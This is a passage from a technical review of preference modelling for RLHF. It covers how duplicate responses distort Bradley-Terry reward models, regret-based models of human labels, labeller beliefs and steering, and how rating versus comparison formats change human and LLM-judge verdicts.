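Preference datasets could be more exposed, because they can mix pairs of responses from the same language model with pairs from different models. In an older set of human judgements of summaries, votes between two summaries from the same model were 1.17 times as decisive as predicted. That result did not hold in the training portion alone, and Bakshi and colleagues treat the question as unresolved.

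### When the duplicates are equally good

Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, show that a duplicate can change the winner even when labellers have no preference between it and the original. Their experiment uses answers to the request "Describe Paris" that focus on romance, art or food, and three types of labeller:

- 40 per cent like romance best, then art, then food
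- 30 per cent like food best, then romance, then art
- 30 per cent like art best, then food, then romance

The proof uses an abstract population with the same structure, whose labellers choose with some randomness. The next table applies its win totals to the three topics. Each total includes half a win for the answer against itself.

| Answer about | Win total | Win total after adding a copy of the food answer |
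|---|---|---|
| Romance | 1.59 | 2.04 |
| Art | 1.50 | 2.14 |
| Food | 1.41 | 1.91 |

The copy of the food answer adds one more comparison for each answer. Art beats food in 64 per cent of comparisons, but romance does so in only 45 per cent. The copy therefore helps art more than romance, and art moves into first place.

For the experiment, GPT-4o-mini wrote the descriptions and acted as the labellers. One dataset of 1,000 labels used the three topics, and another added a fourth, "restaurants", which is a near-duplicate of food. Standard training gave romance the highest average score on the first dataset and art the highest on the second, even though the labellers' tastes were the same in both.

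*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) simulates how a similar change affects the trained language model. With two options, RLHF gave almost no probability to the one that most labellers rejected. With a third option added, RLHF gave the rejected option nearly all the probability, even though most labels still favoured its original rival over it.

These fits are a form of what voting theorists call a Borda count, in which an option earns points according to how many others each voter ranks below it. This is the same as adding up its wins in all the pairwise comparisons. *From Independence of Clones to Composition Consistency* (2025) points out that standard RLHF implicitly uses the Borda count, and that this method violates independence of clones, the condition that copies of a candidate should not affect whether that candidate or one of its rivals wins. The paper adds that a method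 satisfying the condition would also prevent the failure that Xu and colleagues found. Vote splitting hurts the type of response that has copies, while the Borda count can help or hurt it. Both problems arise because the method counts a copy as a new candidate.

Some training methods are sensitive even to near-duplicates that no labeller has seen. Xu and colleagues examine inclusive learning, which is supposed to write each type of response as often as people prefer it. It treats a response's log-probability as its score, so a 60 to 40 preference makes each wording of the preferred type 1.5 times as probable as each wording of the other. If each type has ten possible wordings, the language model writes the preferred type 60 per cent of the time, as intended. If the other type has 100 wordings instead, the preferred type's share falls to 13 per cent. Long answers can be reworded in far more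 ways than short ones, so Xu and colleagues expect this method to favour long answers.

### Giving near-duplicates less weight

Halpern and colleagues treat near-duplicates as a natural first test for reward learning, because a language model's answers to one prompt often cluster around a few meanings and styles. Procaccia and colleagues propose a remedy. They place the responses on a map, where similar texts lie close together, and give each response a weight equal to the share of the map that is closer to it than to any other response in the pool. Training then minimises

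$$-\sum_{x,y} w(x)\,w(y)\,p(x \succ y)\,\ln P(x \succ y) \;+\; \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_{x} w(x)\,r(x)^2.$$

Here $w$ is the weight, $p(x \succ y)$ the share of labels that favour $x$ over $y$, and $P(x \succ y)$ the Bradley-Terry prediction. The last term, with strength $\lambda$, stops the scores from growing without limit.

Suppose the map is a square with responses in three of its corners. The response in the corner between the other two has a weight of 0.25, and the outer two have 0.375 each. Placing a fourth response beside one of the outer two splits that corner's area between them. Together they have a weight of 0.42, while the other outer response drops slightly to 0.34 and the middle one to 0.24. Near-duplicates therefore count for about as much together as the original did alone. In the Paris example, if the two food answers share a weight of one third, the average win rate is 0.53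 for romance and 0.50 for art, which puts romance back in first place.

Procaccia and colleagues prove that this works for any new response similar enough to an existing one. For any tolerance, however small, there is a distance on the map within which a new response changes no existing score by more than that tolerance and gets a score within that tolerance of its neighbour's. The ordinary fit has no such guarantee. In the Paris experiment, the weighted method gave each topic about the same average score with and without the restaurant answers.

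The guarantee depends on the assumptions that the dataset contains enough labels for every pair to reflect the population's preferences, and that each labeller's liking for a response changes smoothly across the map. The second assumption implies that labellers split almost evenly between a response and any sufficiently close duplicate.

That is not true of C, a clumsier version of B that loses to B 95 to 5. Suppose the method gives A half of the total weight and B and C a quarter each. A's weighted win rate is then 0.525 and B's is 0.5875, so B still comes first although most labellers prefer A to B. A would overtake B only if C's weight fell below one ninth. Merging B and C would solve the problem, because the comparisons between them would disappear and A would win 55 to 45. Procaccia and colleagues also suggest grouping similar responses, but their reason is that each response in a real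 dataset may appear in only one comparison.

Both remedies are risky because texts that are close on the map can differ greatly in quality. Two answers about a medicine could be identical except for a misplaced decimal point in the dose. Labellers who spot the error should strongly prefer the correct answer, and the reward model needs to learn that preference. Low weights would weaken this training signal, and merging the answers would remove it.

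The weights also depend on which map the developer uses. The weighting approximates a dataset that covers the whole map evenly, so a response far from all the others can get a large weight. Procaccia and colleagues report similar results with other maps in their experiment. They make no claim about how common near-duplicates are in practice, and note that ordinary answers to "Describe Paris" may not fall into such separate categories.

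### What the pooled labels leave out

Fitting a separate reward model to each group's labels would remove the contradictions in these examples, but not those caused by a decoy. To tell pooling from a decoy effect, a researcher could show the same people a pair of responses with and without a third. If individuals keep their preferences between the original two while the ratio of total choices changes, the cause is pooling.

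Scoring each group separately leaves open how to combine the scores. In the Paris example, if every labeller always follows their own ranking, 70 per cent prefer romance to art, 70 per cent prefer art to food, and 60 per cent prefer food to romance. No single ranking agrees with all three majorities, so they don't establish a correct winner for the copy to displace. The flaw is that the result depends on how many food answers happen to be in the pool. The example with A, B and C is clearer, because A beats both of the others.

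Pooled labels also don't show how strongly people feel. Procaccia and colleagues describe two populations choosing between responses A and B. In the first population, everyone picks B two thirds of the time. In the second, half of the people pick B almost every time, and the other half pick it about a third of the time. Two thirds of the labels favor B in both cases, so no training method can distinguish the populations using these labels, however many there are. But the average strength of preference is modest in the first population and can be arbitrarily large in the second.

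## Judging behaviour by what the agent could have done

Giving near-duplicates less weight keeps the basic assumption of reward modelling, which is that each label reflects a comparison of two fixed scores. Researchers who train robots and other agents have questioned that assumption. Their labellers judge short clips of behaviour, such as a few seconds of simulated driving, and can often see what else the agent could have done.

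Developers fit a reward function to these labels much as they fit a reward model to labels on text, except that the reward function gives a reward to each step of behaviour. Because people label whole clips, developers have to assume a rule for how people judge a clip.

### Summed reward and regret

The usual rule is summed reward. It adds up the rewards of all the steps in a clip, $R = \sum_t r_t$, and treats the total as the clip's Bradley-Terry score:

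$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R_1 - R_2)}}.$$

The rival rule uses regret, which is how far a piece of behaviour falls short of the best the actor could have done from the same starting point. Let $V(s)$ be the total reward that the agent could still collect from situation $s$ if it acted as well as possible. When actions have predictable results,

$$\text{regret} = V(\text{start}) - \big(R + V(\text{end})\big), \qquad P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\text{regret}_2 - \text{regret}_1)}}.$$

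The term $V(\text{end})$ includes the reward the agent could still earn after the clip stops, so an agent is not penalised just because the clip ends before it reaches its goal.

Suppose two clips both run to the end of a task, so no further reward can be earned. In clip 1, the agent earns −2, the best possible result from its starting point. In clip 2, it earns −1 but could have earned +5. Clip 2 has the higher summed reward by one point, so the summed-reward rule predicts that it will get 73 per cent of the labels. Regret is 0 for clip 1 and 6 for clip 2, so the regret rule predicts that clip 1 will get 99.8 per cent.

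Clip 1 resembles the proposer who offers 8/2 because no fairer offer is available, and clip 2 resembles the proposer who could have offered an equal split but didn't. The comparison is limited because regret doesn't measure intention. A clumsy agent and a malicious one get the same score if they make the same moves.

If both clips start from the same situation, $V(\text{start})$ is the same for both and cancels out. If both also end the task, regret and summed reward give the same predictions. Developers usually treat each complete chatbot answer as a single step, in which case two answers to the same prompt meet both conditions. The choice between the rules therefore matters little for ordinary chatbot comparisons, but more for agents that labellers judge partway through a long task.

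### How well regret predicts people's labels

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues proposed the regret rule in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022). In one of their examples, an agent loses a point for every step it takes before reaching a goal. One clip shows two steps towards the goal and the other two steps away from it. Both clips earn −2, so summed reward predicts that labels will split evenly between them. But each step away also adds a step to the journey back, which gives the second clip a regret of 4. The regret rule therefore predicts that 98 per cent of labels will favour the first clip.

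Another example compares a clip of a car speeding towards a brick wall with a clip of a car that avoids a crash and only scrapes the wall. The first clip stops before the impact, so its summed reward is higher, but Knox and colleagues expect most people to prefer the second.

To test the rules on people, the researchers recruited workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to label clips of a delivery vehicle on a grid of streets. Each move subtracts 1 point on ordinary road and 2 on brick. A coin adds 1, a roadblock subtracts 1, reaching the destination adds 50 and hitting a sheep subtracts 50. The workers learned these values first, so the researchers could calculate the summed reward and regret of every clip. Regret predicted the labels better than summed reward did, and reward functions fitted with the regret rule led to better driving.

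*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) used the same grid and gives figures for people who labelled without any steering. Two groups of these people preferred the clip with lower regret 69 to 70 per cent of the time, but the clip with higher summed reward only 54 to 55 per cent of the time. Both clips in each of those pairs had the same starting point, so the labels show that people consider where a clip leaves the agent, but cannot show whether they compare it with what was possible at the start.

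A third group is more relevant to that question because most of its pairs had different starting points. In that group, regret matched 56 per cent of labels and summed reward matched 49 per cent, so neither rule did much better than chance. Knox is an author of every study of regret and of labellers' beliefs described here, so the studies are not independent of one another.

### What the labels can reveal about the rewards

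Knox and colleagues also prove that unlimited labels generated by the regret rule are enough to recover a reward function with the same best behaviour as the true one, whereas labels generated by summed reward are not always enough.

Adding 2 to the reward for every step, for the agent that loses a point per step, raises the summed reward of every three-step clip by 6. The differences between clips of equal length stay the same, so the labels predicted from summed reward do too. But the agent now gains a point per step and does best by never reaching its goal. The labels predicted under the regret rule would change, because the best behaviour has changed.

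Luck causes a different problem. Suppose an agent can take a safe option worth nothing, or a gamble with an even chance of losing 10 or winning a prize. The gamble is worth taking only if the prize is above 10. Someone who judges by summed reward, and never makes a mistake, ranks winning above the safe option and the safe option above losing, whether the prize is 9 or 11. These labels don't reveal whether the gamble is wise. Knox and colleagues therefore use a more general definition of regret, which replaces the actual result of each action with its expected result:

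$$\text{regret} = \sum_t \big[V(s_t) - Q(s_t, a_t)\big].$$

Here $Q(s_t, a_t)$ is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes action $a_t$ in situation $s_t$ and acts as well as possible afterwards. Under this definition, buying a lottery ticket is a mistake even if the ticket wins. The labels then favour the gamble when the prize is 11 and the safe option when it is 9.

Summed reward is the default assumption, so a developer can easily apply it when people are judging by regret. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines this mismatch. The fitted numbers then measure how far each action falls short of the best one available, but the developer takes them for rewards. An agent that always picks the action with the highest number still behaves well, which may help explain why the standard method often works even though it describes people's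 judgements poorly.

### What labellers believe the agent can do

Regret compares the agent's behaviour with a perfect agent's, but labellers may compare it with what they think this agent can manage. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a long road inland. The short road is better for a car that steers perfectly, but the long road is better for one that sometimes swerves, even if the clip shows it driving along the cliff without trouble. The paper's formula has the same form as the regret rule, but it values each action by how the labeller expects the agent to behave afterwards.

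They tested whether such beliefs affect labels by recruiting 259 people to compare videos from a driving simulator. One group first watched the car obey the traffic laws and overtake a slower vehicle safely. A second group watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third saw no introductory video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips, all showing legal driving. In each pair, the car drove faster in one clip and more cautiously in the other. For example, it might overtake a slow driver in one and stay behind in the other.

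After attention checks and some random removals to equalise the groups, each group had 46 people. Those who had seen the crash preferred cautious driving more than those who had seen the safe overtaking (p = 0.015). The effect was small (Cliff's delta = 0.31). If we drew one person at random from each of these two groups and ignored ties, the person who had seen the crash would have the more cautious average about 66 per cent of the time. Neither group differed significantly from the people who saw no video.

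The crash may have made people more worried about road safety in general, without changing what they thought of this car. To check, Dandekar and colleagues asked participants which skills the car still needed to learn, and had GPT-4 rate the answers for safety. The ratings were lower after the crash video, which suggests that beliefs about the car did change but does not prove that those beliefs caused the change in labels. The analysis also included only answers that participants gave with extreme confidence, and the introductory video could have affected which answers those were.

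If labellers' beliefs affect their labels, accurate beliefs should usually produce better agents. In a simplified setting with error-free labels, Dandekar and colleagues prove that misjudging the value of one action by $\delta$ lowers the trained agent's total discounted reward by at most $\delta/(1-\gamma)$, where $\gamma$ is the weight of each step's reward relative to the step before. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the limit is $10\delta$, because in the worst case the agent repeats its mistake at every step.

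They also simulated an agent crossing a grid with cliffs. The agent sometimes moved at random, and the simulated labellers were either right or wrong about how often.

| How often the labeller thinks the agent moves at random | Average result: never random | 10% random | 30% random | 50% random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 7.92 | 3.11 | −4.07 | −8.45 |
| 10% | 3.49 | 1.47 | −4.92 | −10.91 |
| 30% | 1.71 | −0.88 | −3.70 | −8.18 |
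| 50% | 3.47 | −0.32 | −4.14 | −7.36 |

Accurate beliefs gave the best result in three of the four columns. In the other, the agent moved at random 10 per cent of the time and did better when the labeller assumed it never moved at random. Labels that assumed perfect control led the two most erratic agents too close to the cliffs, though the gain from accurate beliefs was modest.

### When the learner assumes the wrong alternatives

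A learning system can also be wrong about which alternatives a person considered. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts in flashy packaging because she has not noticed a cheaper packet with more peanuts. A robot that assumes she considered both infers that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

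The error comes from the option set that the robot puts into the logit formula. Suppose the robot thinks the flashy packet is equally likely to be worth one point more or one point less to the shopper than the plain one. If she considered both, her buying the flashy packet raises the probability that she values it more from 50 to 73 per cent. If she saw only that packet, the purchase should not change the robot's belief, because she would have bought it either way.

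Freedman and colleagues measured the effect of such errors in simulations, without human participants. A simulated person demonstrated a route across a grid with patches of lava, choosing the best route from a limited set. The robot then inferred the rewards while assuming the person had chosen from a different set. In the typical case the error did no harm, because the robot still learned the same best behaviour.

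The errors sometimes cancelled out on average. When one set contains the other and both include the best route, the person demonstrates the same route whichever set she is choosing from. Swapping the two sets then turns a harmful error into an equally helpful one, so the expected net harm is zero if both versions are equally likely.

The largest losses occurred when the person could not choose the best route, the robot thought she could, and her actual options and the options the robot assumed each included routes missing from the other. The loss could then be ten times the largest loss in the most similar cases. In the extreme case, the robot thinks the person chose the worst route available and learns the opposite of what she wants.

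A robot can misread a person's choice if it assumes she considered options that she didn't. In one simulation, the person considered only routes that ended at the goal, since people tend to think of a goal as the end of the journey. The robot also considered a route that avoided the lava but never reached the goal. It therefore treated her long route through some lava as a deliberate rejection of the safer one, and learned badly wrong rewards.

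When preference labels compare clips, the learner has a record of the option set, which is the two clips, but not of which of the agent's alternatives the labeller noticed. In the earlier example, a labeller who overlooks the route worth +5 will think that clip 2 did as well as possible. The labeller then sees zero regret in both clips, so the labels split evenly. A learner that assumes the labeller saw the route will infer that the route was worth only −1.

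### Changing the labellers instead of the formula

A developer could look for a formula that describes people better, or get people to label in the way the formula assumes. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (journal version 2026) tried the second approach, one of several remedies for labels that depend on alternatives. They used three methods to steer some labellers towards summed reward and others towards regret.

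The first was to show one group the summed reward beside each clip and another group the regret, which appeared on screen as "opportunity cost". Nobody told them to use these numbers. This only tested how much labels can change, because in real projects the developer is still trying to find out the rewards.

The second was training, in which labellers learned to calculate either the summed reward or the best final score still within reach. For clips with the same start, ranking by that best final score gives the same order as ranking by regret. Labellers practised on 18 pairs and received feedback on 12 of them. The question on the screen also changed, for example to ask which path had the highest score so far, so the experiment does not separate the effect of the training from that of the question.

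The third changed only the question. The neutral version was "Which path do you prefer?" Labellers saw "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" for summed reward and "Which path reflects better decision-making?" for regret.

The table shows the percentage of labels that matched each rule, first in the neutral group and then in the group steered towards that rule.

| Change | People per group | Match with summed reward | Match with regret |
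|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers displayed | 39 to 43 | 48.6% → 75.3% | 55.9% → 75.8% |
| Training, same task | 10 | 53.7% → 75.5% | 68.8% → 75.4% |
| Training, then a new task | 10 | 60.0% → 86.3% | 72.9% → 72.6% |
| New question | 9 | 54.8% → 65.2% | 69.9% → 68.7% |

Displaying the numbers had a large effect in both directions, and so did training people to use summed reward. Training in regret raised the match by about 7 points in the original task, but made no difference when people had to apply it to a new task with different rewards, in which a spaceship crossed an asteroid field.

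Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that learning to calculate regret and then learning a second task tired people out. The regret group rated the difficulty of staying focused at 2.4 on a seven-point scale, compared with 1.2 for the summed-reward group, and was less confident in calculating its assigned quantity. The neutral group's labels also fitted regret fairly well already, which left less room for improvement.

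Changing the question raised the match with summed reward by about 10 points but did not raise the match with regret. A further experiment, with ten people per group, added tunnels that sent the vehicle to a random place. The question about decision-making lowered the match with regret from 65.9 to 61.2 per cent, though not significantly. Another question, "Which path do you prefer to start with?", was meant to raise the match with a variant of regret that gives the agent credit for good luck. That match rose only from 67.8 to 69.4 per cent, but on a measure that allows for random error in people's choices, the labels fitted ordinary regret significantly better. Developers who reword a question therefore cannot assume that people will read it as intended.

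The samples are a weakness throughout. The researchers excluded people who failed a comprehension test or preferred a clip that ended in disaster to one that did not, which removed 33 of the 60 people in the main question experiment. In the training experiment they dropped 9 of 19 people in each of the neutral and summed-reward groups but only 1 of 11 in the regret group, so the people who remained may differ between groups in more than their training. The significance tests also count each label separately, although each person supplied about 50.

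### Better-matched labels and better agents

Labels that fit the assumed rule are useful only if they lead to better behaviour. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues fitted reward functions to portions of each dataset and counted how often the resulting agent was near-optimal, meaning it closed at least 90 per cent of the gap between random driving and the best possible driving. Steering the labels usually raised this count.

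Training people in summed reward in the original task was the clearest exception. Their labels matched the rule much better than the neutral group's, yet reward functions fitted to those labels with the same rule performed poorly. The likely reason is the problem with adding a constant to every step's reward. Even accurate labels give no information about the constant when the two clips are the same length, and only 72 of the 500 pairs included a clip that ended early. The agents improved when the researchers added 50 computer-labelled pairs in which one clip reached the destination early.

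Training in regret also seemed to produce better agents in the spaceship task, even though the labels matched regret no better than before. The researchers compared the agents by looking at graphs, without a significance test, so the improvement may be partly due to chance.

### Does steering distort what people value?

A developer who teaches people to label by a formula may learn the formula instead of what people value. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues reply that they try to change only how labellers turn their values into labels, not the values themselves. They also consider whether the interventions simply taught people more about the rewards. If so, one group's labels should have fitted both rules best, but in the three main experiments each rule best fitted the labels of the group steered towards it.

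This is good evidence that people learned different rules, but it does not settle the larger worry about distorting people's values. The participants applied point values the researchers gave them for coins, roadblocks and sheep, so the experiments could not have distorted their own values. When people judge a chatbot's answers about medicine or politics, the developer has no list of correct rewards to compare their labels with, and so cannot check for distortion that way.

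The labellers' own opinions give some reason for concern about summed reward. On a scale from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed), people trained to use summed reward rated their agreement with the rule they were taught at 4.2 on average, compared with 6.3 for people trained to use regret. The summed-reward group evidently recorded some preferences that they did not share.

Whether such labels mislead depends on how the developer uses them. Someone told to count only what happens within the clip will prefer a car speeding towards a wall to one that scrapes it. A learner that assumes labels reflect the total reward within each clip can interpret that preference correctly, provided other clips show the crash. But anyone who later treats the label as a judgement of which car was driven better will draw the wrong conclusion, so the developer should record what the labellers were asked and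 how they were trained.

Not telling labellers which rule to use doesn't guarantee neutral labels either. When asked only "Which path do you prefer?", each person can choose their own rule, and the developer doesn't find out which. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite studies by Treiman and colleagues (2024, 2025) in which people who believed their answers would train a system sometimes overrode their own judgement to teach it the norms they wanted. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also suggest collecting separate labels under different rules, because each rule provides different information. In a lottery, labels based on summed reward show that winning is better than losing, while labels based on regret show that buying the ticket was unwise.

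Dandekar and colleagues distinguish informing labellers from manipulating them. They recommend showing labellers a representative sample of the agent's current behaviour, including its failures, and repeating this as training changes the agent. A developer could use the same procedure but show only successes to get labels that favour bolder behaviour, and the labellers would have no way of knowing.

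## One response, a pair, or the whole set of cases

Developers also decide how much a labeller sees at once. The labeller may rate one response, choose between two, or, in principle, look at every case that a rule would decide. Some qualities are easier to judge in one format than in another, so the same person's verdict can change with the format.

### Judging separately and judging together

Psychologists call judging one item alone "separate evaluation" and judging items side by side "joint evaluation". Hsee found that attributes that are hard to judge alone gain weight in joint evaluation. Suppose one answer about a medicine lists 12 side effects with no spelling mistakes, and another lists 20 but has two spelling mistakes. Someone who sees only one answer cannot tell whether its list is thorough but can easily spot the mistakes, so the shorter answer may get the higher mark. Someone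 who sees both can tell that the second list is more thorough, and may prefer the longer answer.

Either verdict can be right. Users normally read one answer, so separate evaluation is closer to real use. But if the eight missing side effects are serious, comparing the answers corrects an oversight. Comparing can also lead raters to give weight to a difference that no user would notice or care about.

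People can also judge two cases together instead of two options. Barak-Corren and colleagues (2018) studied how people judge two moral dilemmas considered together. Someone who judges the dilemmas separately may rely on different principles without noticing, and seeing both could expose the mismatch. Hao and Lewis cite this study, among others, for their point about separate and joint judgement, and they add that a forced choice can also change the answers.

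### The same answers, rated and compared

In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) had people rate single answers from Alpaca-7B, an early open language model, on a scale from 1 to 7. People also compared pairs of answers and said which was better, or that the two were equal. The researchers converted each pair of ratings into a preference (a 5 beats a 4) and checked it against the direct comparison. They did the same with GPT-3.5 as the labeller.

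| Verdict from marks against direct comparison | People (500 pairs) | GPT-3.5 (42,000 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Same verdict | 40.6% | 42.0% |
| One says equal, the other names a winner | 45.0% | 49.1% |
| Opposite winners | 14.2% | 8.9% |

The two formats therefore disagreed on about 59 per cent of the pairs that people judged, but most of these disagreements involved a tie, and outright reversals were much rarer. Ties were easy to produce with marks because people gave many answers the top mark of 7.

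Even the reversals may have little to do with the format. Bansal and colleagues measured how often one person's comparisons matched the majority of three others, giving half credit when only one side said "equal", and found 62.7 per cent agreement. Applying the same scoring to the marks and the comparisons gives about 63 per cent (40.6 plus half of 45.0). By this rough measure, changing the format caused no more disagreement than changing the person.

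People are also inconsistent when they repeat the same comparison. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants compared pairs of chatbot responses and repeated the task three days later. They preferred the same response both times in 51 of 75 cases (68 per cent). The rate was 74 per cent when they had first rated one response much better, and 59 per cent when they had rated it only slightly better. In the data from Bansal and colleagues, when the marks and the comparison each produced a winner, the winners differed 34 per cent of the time, which is close to the rate at which these ten people changed their minds. The tasks differ and the sample of ten is tiny, but a study comparing formats needs to repeat the same format as a control.

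Such inconsistency does more harm when it doesn't cancel out across labellers, and Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that it often doesn't. They hold that many labels are answers people construct on the spot from cues in the question, rather than settled preferences. In two datasets, they found that inconsistency leaned in particular directions. Removing the most inconsistent annotators flipped the majority verdict on harm for 18.6 per cent of prompts.

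Some evidence suggests that the format affects the trained model too. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's ratings and another on its comparisons. For the second, they used the Bradley-Terry formula and dropped the ties, which made up 47 per cent of the comparisons. Each reward model then picked the best of 64 Alpaca answers to each of 553 new prompts, and people judged the picks against answers from OpenAI's DaVinci-003.

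When people compared answers directly, Alpaca won 33.9 per cent of the time without any selection, 39.2 per cent with the reward model trained on marks, and 45.1 per cent with the one trained on comparisons. When people gave marks instead, the gain over no selection was 5.0 points with the model trained on marks and 4.3 with the one trained on comparisons. The six-point advantage of training on comparisons had disappeared, and the small reversal is well within chance. A developer who both trains and tests with comparisons may overestimate how much better the answers will seem to users who read one at a time.

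### When a comparison magnifies the wrong difference

Judging answers side by side can draw attention to differences that should not count. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, tested this using only language models as judges, not humans. They recorded which of two chatbot answers the judge preferred, then rewrote the losing answer to sound more assertive, more elaborate or more flattering. The rewriting instructions prohibited changing the facts. They counted a flip if the judge then preferred the rewritten answer.

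Across four judges from the Llama and Qwen families, an average of about 35 per cent of the direct comparisons flipped. When the judges gave each answer a mark from 1 to 7 and the researchers compared the marks, about 9 per cent flipped. The three kinds of rewriting had almost the same effect.

Not every flip is an error, since a judge of general quality might reasonably care about tone. Tripathi and colleagues therefore ran another test in which each prompt came with three formatting rules that a program could check, such as a number of paragraphs or a list of keywords. When two answers both followed every rule, the judges gave them identical scores in 85 to 93 per cent of cases, but declared a tie in only 2 to 7 per cent of direct comparisons.

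A scale on which most answers tie could be stable because it is insensitive. To rule this out, the researchers compared answers that followed every rule with answers that broke one, two or three. Direct comparisons and marks both usually identified the better answer. When the worse answer was rewritten to sound assertive, direct comparisons became much less accurate, especially if that answer broke only one or two rules, while the accuracy of the marks barely changed.

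*Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), however, favours comparisons. Its human annotators made aesthetic judgements both by comparing items and by giving marks from 1 to 5. The rank correlation between each annotator and the group, where 1 means an identical order, ranged from 0.78 to 0.92 for comparisons and from 0.71 to 0.87 for marks. The annotators also used the scale differently. One gave an average mark of 2.3 and another 3.65, and the share of extreme marks (1 or 5) ranged from 10 to 81 per cent.

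Hsee's finding suggests why the two studies got different results. A judge can check a formatting rule from one answer, so a second answer mainly adds distractions. Beauty has no such standard, so a second item gives the annotator something to compare against. But agreement is weaker evidence than accuracy, because annotators who are all misled by the same confident tone will also agree. Neither study establishes which format suits human judgements of ordinary chatbot answers.

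### A consistency test that needs only pairs

Developers can check for comparison-dependent judgement even if no labeller sees more than two responses. If labellers prefer A to B 70 per cent of the time and B to C 70 per cent of the time, then under the Bradley-Terry model they should prefer A to C 84.5 per cent of the time. Developers can collect labels on A against C to see whether this prediction holds.

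If labellers prefer A to C only 70 per cent of the time, the log-odds are 0.85 lower than predicted. With 100 labels for each of the three pairs, the standard error of that shortfall is about 0.38, so the test would only just detect it. Datasets with one label per pair cannot be used for this test.

*Preference Modeling with Context-Dependent Salient Features* (Bower and Balzano, 2020) gives an example from Kaufman and colleagues (2017), who showed people maps of legislative districts, two at a time, and asked which was more compact. People chose district A over B 100 per cent of the time, B over C 67 per cent of the time, and A over C only 70 per cent of the time. From the first two results, the Bradley-Terry model predicts that people would choose A over C nearly 100 per cent of the time.

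Bower and Balzano take this as a sign that people attended to different features in different pairs. But disagreement between people could produce the same figures. If 67 per cent of people rank the districts A, B, C, another 3 per cent rank them A, C, B, and 30 per cent rank them C, A, B, all three percentages match, even though nobody's ranking changes. A failed test shows that one set of scores cannot describe the group, but not that any individual judged inconsistently.

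Asking each person about all three pairs gives a sharper test. Someone may prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, a cycle that is inconsistent with any ranking. Random error alone can produce cycles, but if a person's answers are independent and follow Bradley-Terry with that person's own scores, both directions of the cycle are equally likely. With the percentages above, the chance of a cycle is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.155 in one direction and 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.845 in the other, and both come to 7.6 per cent. The two chances are equal for every such person, so they are equal for any mixture of them. A clear excess of cycles in one direction would therefore mean that some people's judgements depend on the pair.

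Tripathi and colleagues looked for such inconsistencies in two Llama 3 models used as judges. The smaller model preferred A to B and B to C but not A to C in 10.8 per cent of cases, and the larger did so in 7.6 per cent. These totals do not separate the two directions, so they cannot distinguish error from dependence on the pair. In a related test, the models ranked three answers at once. Replacing one of them reversed the order of the other two in 7 to 17 per cent of cases.

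### Different pairs, different attributes

Bower and Balzano turn their explanation of the district data into a formula. Each item has a known value on several features, and each feature has a weight $w$. People comparing two items use only the features that stand out, which the researchers take to be the $t$ features on which the items differ most. The log-odds of preferring item $i$ to item $j$ are then

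$$\ln\frac{P(i \succ j)}{P(j \succ i)} = \sum_{k \in \tau(i,j)} w_k\,(U_{ik} - U_{jk}).$$

Here $U_{ik}$ is item $i$'s value on feature $k$, and $\tau(i,j)$ is the set of features that stand out when $i$ and $j$ are compared. If every feature stands out in every pair, the formula is the ordinary Bradley-Terry model, with each item's score equal to the weighted sum of its feature values.

Suppose three answers have the following values, every weight is 0.2, and only one feature stands out in each pair.

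| Answer | Accuracy | Detail | Warmth | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 3 | 0 | 7 |
| B | 0 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| C | 2 | 0 | 4 | 6 |

A and B differ most in accuracy, which favours A by 4 points. That gives log-odds of 0.8, so A wins 69 per cent of the time. B and C differ most in detail, and B wins 69 per cent of the time. A and C differ most in warmth, and C wins 69 per cent of the time, although A has the highest total. The cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A would occur about 33 per cent of the time, against 3 per cent for the reverse cycle. The sharper test is used to detect this kind of imbalance.

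An ordinary reward model trained on equal numbers of these pairs would give all three answers the same score. A model given the feature that stood out in each pair could recover the weights and rank A first. Fitting it is still logistic regression, with the ignored features set to zero, so it is no harder. Bower and Balzano report that the method performed well on real comparisons of districts and shoes.

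Applying the method to chatbot answers would be difficult, because the developer must know the relevant features and the rule that determines when they stand out. The developer also could not learn the weight of a feature that never stands out, however many labels they collected. The method treats the ranking based on all the features as the true one, which is plausible if the labeller overlooked something, but less so if the labeller has good reason to give warmth more weight in some comparisons.

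### What the fitted scores mean when the formula is wrong

Training returns a set of scores whether or not the labels pass the consistency test. Pukdee and colleagues work out what those scores represent. Let $f$ be the share of all comparisons that involve a given pair for a given prompt, $p$ the share of its labels that favour one response, and $\hat p$ the share that Bradley-Terry predicts. The average training loss is

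$$\text{constant} + \sum_{\text{pairs}} f\left[\,p\ln\frac{p}{\hat p} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-\hat p}\right].$$

The expression in brackets is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when the prediction matches the labels and grows as they differ more. Training therefore finds the closest Bradley-Terry approximation to the labels, and the factor $f$ gives more weight to pairs that are compared more often.

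If labellers prefer A to B, B to C and A to C 70 per cent of the time each, and all three pairs are equally common, the best fit predicts 64 per cent for the first two and 76 per cent for A over C, each about six points off. If the developer instead collects nine times as many labels on each of the first two pairs as on A against C, the predictions become 69, 69 and 83 per cent, although labellers judge every pair just as before.

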